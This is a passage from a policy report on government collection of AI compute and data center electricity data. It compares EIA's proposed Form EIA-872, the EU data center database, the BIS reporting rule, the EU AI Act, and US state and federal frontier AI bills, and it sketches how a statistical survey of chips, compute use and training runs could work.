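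Power plants are a closer comparison. EIA publishes the generating capacity, output and fuel use of individual plants by name, including plants as small as 1 MW. The electricity industry has operated under this disclosure for many years despite its worries about competition and sabotage. EIA keeps some items confidential, such as what certain plants pay for fuel. Data centers differ somewhat because people can infer something about the owner's business from a data center's load, but little about the businesses of a power plant's customers from its output. Still, EIA could reasonably publish each large site's capacity and annual electricity consumption while keeping hourly loads, prices and equipment layouts confidential.

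EIA would have to make that distinction before it collects the data, because a CIPSEA pledge on the whole form would also cover each site's annual consumption. Unless Congress settles the matter by law, commenting on the current notice is probably the best opportunity for people who want site-level figures.

### The European Union's database

The European Union began compulsory data collection in 2024. Under its revised Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year to a European Commission database, either directly or through national authorities. The threshold is half the one EIA proposes. Operators report their energy and water consumption, how much waste heat they reuse, how much renewable energy they buy, and measures of server capacity, storage and data traffic. Defense and civil protection sites are exempt.

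| | Form EIA-872 (proposed) | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 MW design capacity for computing equipment | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment |
| Duty to answer | Planned, but not stated in the notice | Yes |
| First collection | 2027 | September 2024 |
| Water consumption | Not announced | Yes |
| Publication | Aggregate figures | Aggregate figures for member states and the EU |
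| Training reported separately | Not announced | No |

The Commission's technical assessment, published in 2025, estimated that only a little over a third of the data centers required to report in the first round had done so. The average PUE of those that did was around 1.4, meaning cooling and other overheads added about 40% to the electricity used for computing. The sites that failed to report may well be less efficient, since a company with good numbers and a staff to compile them has less reason not to report. The average PUE across all the sites required to report is therefore likely to be higher.

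Compulsion alone clearly did not produce response rates as high as those EIA gets from refineries. Part of the shortfall was probably due to first-year problems, including new definitions, a short timetable and some national authorities that were not ready. Enforcement was also left to the member states. The closest American equivalent would be a mandatory Form EIA-872 that nobody followed up. EIA has the advantage of running its survey centrally, with staff who are used to phoning late respondents, provided it still has enough of those staff.

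Europe has also struggled with public disclosure. The directive requires operators to publish their information, except where the law protects trade secrets. But the more detailed regulation that set up the database requires the Commission and national governments to keep data on individual sites confidential, on the ground that they affect the owners' commercial interests. In practice, the database gives the public national averages, and people who want the figures for a nearby data center can get them only if the operator has published them.

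That outcome is close to what EIA proposes, but companies under the EU rules do not have the same guarantee of functional separation. The European collection is part of an efficiency policy for data centers, and the Commission is supposed to use its findings to consider further measures, including minimum standards. An operator that reports a high PUE therefore helps build the case for a rule against it. Officials could use American totals in the same way, but they could not use an individual site's response.

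### What the survey would show about AI

Form EIA-872 would count electricity used by every kind of computing, including email, bank records and video streaming, which often run in the same buildings as AI. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of data centers' energy. Applied to the Berkeley total for 2023, that share would be about 18 to 35 TWh. It has very likely grown since. A precise national total would not remove most of the uncertainty about AI's electricity use, which comes from the split between AI and other computing.

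Outsiders could still learn more from the survey. An official average for how much power large sites use for cooling and other equipment would help Epoch AI refine its estimates of chip numbers. A regional breakdown, if EIA could publish one safely, would show where capacity was growing. EIA asked about servers in the pilots, but its notice does not list the survey's questions. If the final form counts AI servers separately, it would give the government its first direct figures on AI hardware.

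Annual electricity figures would not reveal individual training runs. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that training a large model uses 50 GWh. A 100 MW data center running at full load all year uses 876 GWh, so such a run would be about 6% of the site's annual total and could not be distinguished from a busy period of answering users' questions. Training runs have grown since that estimate, and one might now fill a large site for months, but an annual figure still would not reveal it. Electricity use is also an unreliable measure of changes in compute over time, because an operator that replaces old chips with more efficient ones can do far more computing with the same power.

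The survey also would not resolve arguments about how much energy each use of AI takes. ARI notes that published estimates for a single query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Calculating an average would require the electricity used for answering queries and the number of queries, and EIA has announced no plans to collect either.

ARI's proposed split between training and inference would fill part of the gap, but the company that runs the building often can't provide that breakdown. The operator of a colocation center, which rents space and power to other companies, knows how much electricity each tenant draws but usually not what the tenant's servers are doing. A cloud provider that rents out chips is in a similar position, and its contracts may bar it from checking. The developer does know, but Form EIA-872 as proposed would not survey developers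 that only rent their computing.

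## Current and proposed duties to report AI training and compute

Lawmakers in the EU, the US federal government and several US states have passed or proposed laws that require AI developers to report information. Nearly all of these measures create regulatory reporting, in which a developer must send identifiable data to a body that may use the data to act against it. Most use training compute only to decide which developers must report, and do not collect the amount of compute itself.

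### The Commerce Department's quarterly survey

The first US attempt came closest to a regular survey of compute. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing very large AI models and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. The department was to rely on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry to meet defense needs. Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information from any person, expressly including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

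The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used section 705 for years to survey defense suppliers. It also enforces export controls. On 11 September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed a rule that would have made AI reporting quarterly. A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
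- acquiring or possessing a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast links between its machines

The two thresholds fit together well. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach the training threshold in about 30 days:

10²⁰ × 0.40 × 30 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

Such a cluster would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS would therefore have received reports from anyone who owned enough chips to train a covered model in a month, even if they had no plans to train one. If a developer rented its chips, the developer would have reported the training run and the cloud company would have reported the cluster. EIA's powers do not clearly cover both reports.

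After receiving a notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered current and planned training, who owned and possessed the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), how the company protected the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. BIS expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or at least 333 hours per company each year. By comparison, an average petroleum return to EIA takes about an hour and a half.

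If a company asks for confidential treatment under Section 705, the government may not publish or disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalties.

This is much weaker than CIPSEA, mainly because section 705 does not limit the data to statistical purposes. BIS could have used a developer's answers in its export-control work, and the White House could have used them to decide whether to intervene in a particular company. The proposal was regulatory reporting, even though it looked like a survey and BIS would have run it like one.

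### Objections to the rule and its end

The Center for Data Innovation, a branch of the technology think tank ITIF, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that compute is a poor measure of risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute may be fairly harmless, while a more efficient model below the threshold could be dangerous. The Center wanted BIS to use performance thresholds that would change as AI improved. It pointed out that the Commerce Department's own AI Safety Institute already assessed risk by capability in its draft guidelines.

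Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. BIS wanted six months' notice of planned training, which a performance threshold could not have provided. Outsiders can also check compute more easily than a developer's account of its model's abilities.

The Center's objection is nonetheless a good one against using compute alone to find dangerous models, and it grows stronger as training becomes more efficient. It matters less for statistics, because a survey meant to measure total training compute could miss many small runs without much harm, while a regulator fails if it misses one dangerous model. EIA's weekly petroleum samples, for example, leave out about 10% of the volume by design, and the national totals are still useful.

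The Center also worried that asking who owned and possessed the weights of open-source models would burden informal contributors and discourage them from taking part, since many people may develop such a model together and anyone can copy it. This concern seems less serious at a threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations. Whoever pays for that much computation is unlikely to be an informal volunteer, and could answer questions about the training run even if nobody knew who held copies of the finished model. The Center agreed that collecting data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and did not oppose it in principle.

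Other critics, including some Republicans in Congress, thought Biden was stretching a wartime supply law to regulate a commercial industry. No court settled the question, but the government had a fairly strong case for asking about chips and training capacity, since section 705 expressly allows studies of industrial capacity. Its case for requiring safety test results was weaker because they provide little information about capacity.

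President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never issued a final rule. The department appears to have published no totals from the reports it already collected. The Defense Production Act let Biden start collecting without waiting for Congress, but it did not require his successor to continue, just as the FTC was not required to continue its Line of Business program.

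### The EU AI Act

The European Union imposes its reporting duty through legislation, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The cluster in the example above would perform that much computation in about three days.

A developer that sells such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually allocate chips well in advance, so they often know before they cross it. The notification must show that the model meets the threshold, but the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size.

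Developers must also keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including the compute used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Many open-source models are exempt, but those with systemic risk are not. The EU therefore has a legal right to the figures that a compute survey would collect. However, it gets them one model at a time, and the Act does not require anyone to add them up and publish a total.

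The Commission must protect trade secrets and ask only for data it strictly needs, but it may use the data to enforce the Act. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce its risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, a far more serious threat than EIA's daily penalties.

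The notification also brings new duties, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures. A developer whose training run uses close to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a reason to choose a low estimate of its compute. Nobody has published good evidence of how often developers do this, and the largest developers are so far above the threshold that a low estimate would not bring them under it.

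These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed delaying other parts of the Act but did not propose changing these dates.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and normally send the office a quarterly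 summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on incidents. This is similar to a statistical product, though the industry is so small that many readers will be able to guess which company an incident involved.

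SB 53 does not require developers to report how much compute they used, so the state learns only that a developer believes it is above the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is also to publish annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

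Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). All of these measures require regulatory reporting, because the states collect the information to learn of dangerous events and make companies respond to them.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its rules for frontier developers resembled the state laws, with incident reports due in 15 days, but the draft would also have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this ban could override all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal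 framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors fixed the ban.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, which the House sent to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It would require these developers to publish a report on each new model and report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

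Heavier duties would apply to "large" developers, those that over the previous three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to register with the department each year and normally send it a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures.

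The table compares the bill as introduced with the earlier rules.

| | Commerce Department rule (2024) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US companies that train covered models or have large clusters | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ per second | 10²⁵ FLOP for notification | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
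| What they report | Training plans, clusters, security and safety tests | That the model meets the threshold, with training compute and energy on request | Incidents and internal-use risks | Incidents, internal-use risks, ownership and audit results |
| Who receives it | BIS | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce and state attorneys general who opt in |
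| How often | Quarterly | Within two weeks of the trigger, then on request | After an incident, and quarterly for large developers | After an incident, quarterly for large developers, and yearly registration |
| Protection | No disclosure on request, unless the president decides otherwise | Trade-secret rules | Exempt from public records law | Access limited to staff who need it, with a public-records exemption for outside assessments |
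| What the recipient may do | Use it for national defense, with no limit to statistics | Investigate, fine, restrict or withdraw a model | Share it with other authorities, and the state can seek fines | Seek fines, order new assessments or suspend a model |

A developer would decide for itself whether it had crossed 10²⁶ operations. The bill requires a report on a new model to include, among other things, its release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training compute. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary could require more information in incident reports by regulation, but a developer with no incidents would not have to file one.

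The registration duty also has a gap. A developer counts as "large" only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests, so a start-up that had raised $5 billion but had no revenue would not have to register. It could train a very large model without telling the government, provided it did not release the model or have an incident.

These omissions would make it harder for the Under Secretary to review the compute threshold, which the bill would require at least every two years. The review would have to take into account more efficient hardware and algorithms and the changing cost of training. Doing this well requires a record of how much compute developers use and what their models can do with it. The bill does not provide for one, so the department might end up relying on Epoch AI. The Under Secretary could also raise the threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if dangerous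 models began to need less compute.

Unlike a statistics law, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue on the basis of the reports they received. Each day of a violation could cost up to $1 million. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

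A developer that reports an incident would therefore be giving evidence to people who can punish it, so its lawyers will probably read terms such as "loss of control" as narrowly as they can. The bill would discourage underreporting by making it potentially very expensive to hide an incident and by letting members of the public, presumably including a developer's employees, report incidents confidentially to the department.

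Its closest thing to official statistics is an annual report to Congress, starting in 2028, with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. The report would help Congress see whether incidents were becoming more common, but it would not show how much training was taking place, so nobody could calculate a rate of incidents per unit of compute.

Trahan has since released a revised bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the original would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the revision would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

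### Bills to license models or limit their growth

Two newer proposals would give the government more control over developers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Information supplied for a license is a clear case of regulatory reporting, because officials use it to decide whether a particular company may sell its product.

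Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since published a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, and the Act is the only one of the three current proposals with formal support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Hashim and colleagues add that the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

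One provision in the SAFE AI draft could lead to regular reporting of compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input to limit. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need accurate, recent figures on how much compute each named developer had used.

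Developers would also have more reason to understate this figure than any other. A company close to its limit might classify some training as research or customer service. The Line of Business accounting dispute was similar, but far less was at stake. On-site evaluators would help because they could check the company's records instead of relying on its return.

An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the language of data collection to describe a regulatory program, which the Energy Department would have run. The Emerging Technology Observatory's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that the program would give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight. That data would have been useful to Congress, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier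 AI* explains that the department would have tested individual models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that developers could not have deployed a model without taking part.

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will need to be reintroduced. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

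Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A future president could undo these arrangements as quickly as Trump undid Biden's.

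### Proposals for statistics on AI

The June discussion draft also proposed using statistical surveys to collect data on AI, in a separate part on the workforce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have to add or improve questions on AI within a year. The surveys include the Annual Business Survey, which goes to companies, and the Current Population Survey, which asks households about work and supplies the unemployment rate. The questions would cover the types of AI people use, how it affects occupations and skills, and what happens to workers.

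The answers would have the ordinary protections of official statistics, so functional separation would apply. But they would describe the use of AI, which existing surveys already measure fairly well, rather than its development. A company could answer every question without revealing how many chips it had or whether it had ever trained a model.

The draft would also have the Bureau of Labor Statistics set up a voluntary program in which AI developers and their customers shared anonymized data on how workers use AI. Developers' own records tell them a great deal about this use. The program would give the Bureau regular contact with frontier developers, which could be useful if Congress later wanted it to ask about compute. But the program could attract very few participants, as EIA's first data center pilot did, and the companies that joined might be those with the most flattering figures.

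Senator Mark Warner has proposed something similar in the Workforce Transparency Act. According to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, developers could submit totals on how people use AI for tasks such as writing, coding and research, and the Labor Department would publish them. Agencies could not hold a company's refusal to take part against it, but a company that knowingly misrepresented its data could face a court order.

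Hawley's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act comes closest to a compulsory survey. It would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies to report AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining every quarter. Reports would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the Labor Department would publish regular summaries. Enough organizations would report that national totals should rarely reveal any one company's data.

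Whether this would count as statistical collection depends on what else the Labor Department could do with the answers. The bill assigns the survey to the Secretary of Labor, whose department also enforces employment laws, so a company that reports 500 layoffs due to AI would want to know whether an investigator could read its return. Congress could remove that doubt by assigning the survey instead to the Bureau of Labor Statistics under a CIPSEA pledge.

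## What a compulsory AI survey would ask

Many people want AI developers to report more to the government, but hardly anyone suggests that a statistical agency should collect the information. No published proposal appears to name EIA as the model for collecting figures on compute or training runs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) comes closest, since it wants EIA to collect data centers' electricity figures. But when ARI addressed AI research in August 2026, it drew on the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

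### Existing proposals

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models, similar to the registers that governments keep for drugs and chemicals. A developer would enter each model before releasing it, giving its size, training data and compute, hardware, and any test results. Twice a year the developer would confirm or update the entry. The government could fine a developer a percentage of its turnover for failing to register, and businesses would have to check that a model was on the register before using it. The register would help a regulator find the companies it regulates, but it would be a poor basis for statistics on compute because it would miss abandoned training runs and any model that a developer kept for its own use.

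Cloud providers could supply some of this information without relying on developers, because they already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think these data can probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work has taken. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records for the government, check what customers tell them, and sometimes cut off customers who break the rules, which together would mean working for a regulator.

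*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) recommends the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a useful framework for requesting information about AI. The Act lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. The paper focuses on what happens after a company releases a model, and the data it suggests collecting would not reveal a training run. That data includes the number of users, the amount of computing used to answer requests from each industry and region, and the minutes per month that a service is down.

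ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, does cover work inside the companies. It would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report any major change within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted these requirements from the 10-Q and 8-K reports that public companies file with the SEC. The government would publish an annual report with aggregate figures.

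The blueprint promises that no developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". This provides only limited functional separation, because the regulator could still use a filing to open an examination, tighten a developer's reporting duties or judge whether the developer was following its own safety framework.

Some developers also want the government to know more. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that policymakers have little insight into how much AI is speeding up its own development. It proposes that developers share measurements with CAISI and that certified outside assessors check them. In Congress, proposals for statistical surveys have mostly been about jobs. The AI DATA Act, which Senator Kelly's office (2026) describes as a way to modernize labor market data, would authorize several Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys and expand their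 coverage of AI.

### Who would answer, and how often

EIA sends different forms to refineries, pipelines, importers and storage terminals because each has data the others don't. An AI agency would have the same reason to survey chip sellers, data center operators and cloud providers as well as developers. It would also miss most of the world's AI compute if it surveyed only frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably still used less than half.

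The table sets out one workable design. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Respondent | Main figures | Threshold | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | AI chips delivered, by model and buyer | 8,000 AI chips a year | Quarterly |
| Data center operators | AI chips on site and electricity used | 1 MW of computing equipment | Quarterly for the largest sites, otherwise yearly |
| Cloud providers | Chips owned, and chip time rented to each large customer | 8,000 AI chips | Quarterly |
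| Developers | Compute by use, large training runs and AI's share of research work | 10²⁶ FLOP a year across all AI development | Quarterly |

The 8,000-chip figure follows from the developers' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running all year at 40% of that speed, performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, so reaching the threshold in a year takes roughly 8,000 chips.

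Most laws and bills on frontier AI apply a threshold of this size to a single model. A survey would do better to apply it to a developer's total for the year, because a developer can split one large run into several smaller ones but can't as easily hide the total. This lower bar would also bring in companies outside the top five, which would make some of the survey's totals safer to publish.

A spending threshold could catch developers that a compute threshold misses. ARI would cover a developer only if it had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that meeting either threshold should be enough. A developer can pay people to write training data, which costs a lot but uses almost no compute, or have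 a machine generate it, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. If the rules apply only to developers that meet both thresholds, a developer can shift between these methods to stay below one of them. Covering developers that meet either threshold would close that loophole, but it would also include some companies that aren't at the frontier.

Quarterly reporting is a compromise, because annual figures would be out of date by the time anyone saw them, and weekly figures would leave little time to check a return from a company that accounts for much of the total. Developers should report the compute they used during the quarter, even if a run hasn't finished. If they reported runs only on completion, a six-month run would add nothing to the total in one quarter and cause a large jump in the next. ARI's four-day notices should not be part of this schedule, because they are meant to let someone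 react.

### Chips held

With a count of AI chips, officials could see how quickly capacity is growing and where. The count would be relevant to export controls, because the government can better judge how significant a foreign buyer's order is if it knows how many chips American companies have. It would also help with planning power lines and generation.

The agency should ask for the number of chips of each model and calculate the total speed itself, because chip makers quote several speeds for the same product. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. If two companies had the same chips but one reported the 16-bit speed and the other the 8-bit speed, the agency would record the other company as having twice the capacity.

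Renting creates a larger problem, because a chip's owner and its user might both count it. A survey could avoid this with a simple balance:

chips available to a company = chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

Suppose a cloud provider owns 500,000 chips and rents 200,000 of them to a developer that owns 50,000. The provider then has 300,000 available and the developer has 250,000, which adds up to the 550,000 they own between them. If each reported every chip it owned or used, the total would be 750,000, because the rented chips would be counted twice.

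A company that wanted to look smaller could leave out chips that were still in boxes, or that belonged to a foreign subsidiary or a separate financing company. The survey's instructions would have to cover each case. Reports from chip sellers would help find missing chips, though sellers often deliver to server makers and may not know who ends up with them.

### Compute by use

The developer would then report how it divided its compute among uses such as large training runs, smaller experiments, generating training data, running AI agents for its own staff, and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. A larger share went to R&D in 2024.

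Without this split, a developer serving a billion users could look the same as one preparing a much more capable model. Congress would also need the split to limit development compute, as the SAFE AI draft would allow, without limiting what customers can use.

It is also easy to misreport, sometimes in good faith. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. During the attempts, the chips run much the same computation as when the model serves customers. A developer could report that compute as serving customers, and a cloud provider that classified work by its technical pattern might make the same mistake. The form should therefore require respondents to state what the output was for. If the developer used the output to improve a model, the compute belongs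 under training.

### Large training runs

For each run above a set size, the agency could ask for start and end dates, the number and type of chips, and total FLOP. Outsiders used to get some of this from developers' papers, but Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

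A record of large runs would give officials the evidence they need to review legal thresholds. If the number of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP rose from five a year to 50, Congress might want to raise the threshold or give CAISI more evaluators. Comparing the compute used in each run with the finished model's test results would also show how quickly training was becoming more efficient.

Plans for future runs would be useful for the same decisions, but they are harder to collect accurately. A developer may expect to start a run in March and then delay it, change its size or cancel it. A forecast can turn out wrong even if the developer reported it honestly, so the agency would have little basis for challenging one.

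### How to count the compute

A developer can report very different compute figures for the same model depending on what it counts. Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the compute the developer uses on the project. The only other public guidelines they know of, from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, recommend leaving out repeated calculations and discarded attempts. Casper and colleagues argue that these exclusions would let developers hide much of their work.

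Whether failed and discarded runs count can determine whether a developer crosses a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and releases the best. It falls below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if it counts only the released version, but its total is 3.2 × 10²⁶ if it counts all four. Casper and colleagues would count all four, because the developer had to compare them to find the best one.

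They would also count the compute used to create training data. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. Producing and filtering this data can take a lot of compute before the training run begins, and a narrow definition of a run would exclude that compute.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", creates a similar loophole. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, V3 gained a good deal from distillation of another DeepSeek model, R1, and the figure left out the cost of training R1. Their rule would count the training of a teacher that the developer built itself. A developer that pays to query another company's model may not know how much compute its queries used, but it can estimate the amount reasonably from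 the price.

*Practical Principles* does not specifically mention reinforcement learning, but its rule to count everything would clearly cover it. That includes the compute for the model's unsuccessful attempts and for any second model that scores them.

Under one of the two exemptions, a developer need not count the compute used to make a model or dataset that others have made freely available, because it often can't find out how much was used and anyone else could start from the same point. Regulators might still count the compute behind a resource that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

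The other exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues worry that developers would do less of this work if it pushed them over a threshold. They acknowledge that developers might label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require a justification that an auditor could check.

These rules are designed to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, so a statistical survey would have to change some of them. If a developer uses one teacher model to train three smaller ones, a regulator can reasonably count the teacher's compute toward each, but a national total should count it only once. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each smaller model took another 0.2 × 10²⁶. The figures for the three smaller models would add up to 9.6 × 10²⁶, although the chips performed only 3.6 × 10²⁶. The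 agency would need one figure for the compute the developer used in the quarter, with every operation counted once, and a separate figure for all the compute that contributed to each large model.

There is less need to exempt safety work from a survey, as long as developers face no consequences for their answers. The agency could ask developers to report it on a separate line. They would then have some reason to exaggerate it, particularly if they expected the agency to publish a total, but the figure would be interesting enough to be worth collecting anyway.

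No set of rules will settle every case. Basic research that helps several models, for example, raises the same problem as the shared costs in the FTC's Line of Business programme. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized report in which the developer explains its estimates and exemptions. They also want officials to update the standards regularly, perhaps every quarter or twice a year. If a survey agency changed its definitions that often, it probably couldn't compare one year with the next, so it would need to recalculate earlier figures whenever it made a large change.

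### Checking one training run

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud provider and uses them for 90 days to train one model. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the developer achieves 40% of that on average, a share known as utilization. The compute for the run is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the electricity is:

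100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts × 90 days × 24 hours per day ≈ 302 GWh

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is plausible but would vary between sites. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2025 are 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power and computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. The agency would need to know which chips were on site before it converted between electrical power and computing power.

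Four companies might each report part of this run.

| Respondent | Figure reported | What the agency could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | 100,000 chips delivered | The run can't have exceeded 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips' limit at full speed | Whether anyone switched the chips on |
| Data center operator | 302 GWh used | The chips were busy for most of the 90 days | Who was using them, or for what |
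| Cloud provider | 216 million chip-hours rented to the developer | How much chip time the developer had | How efficiently the developer used it |
| Developer | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The compute behind the model | Whether the figure is true, without the other returns |

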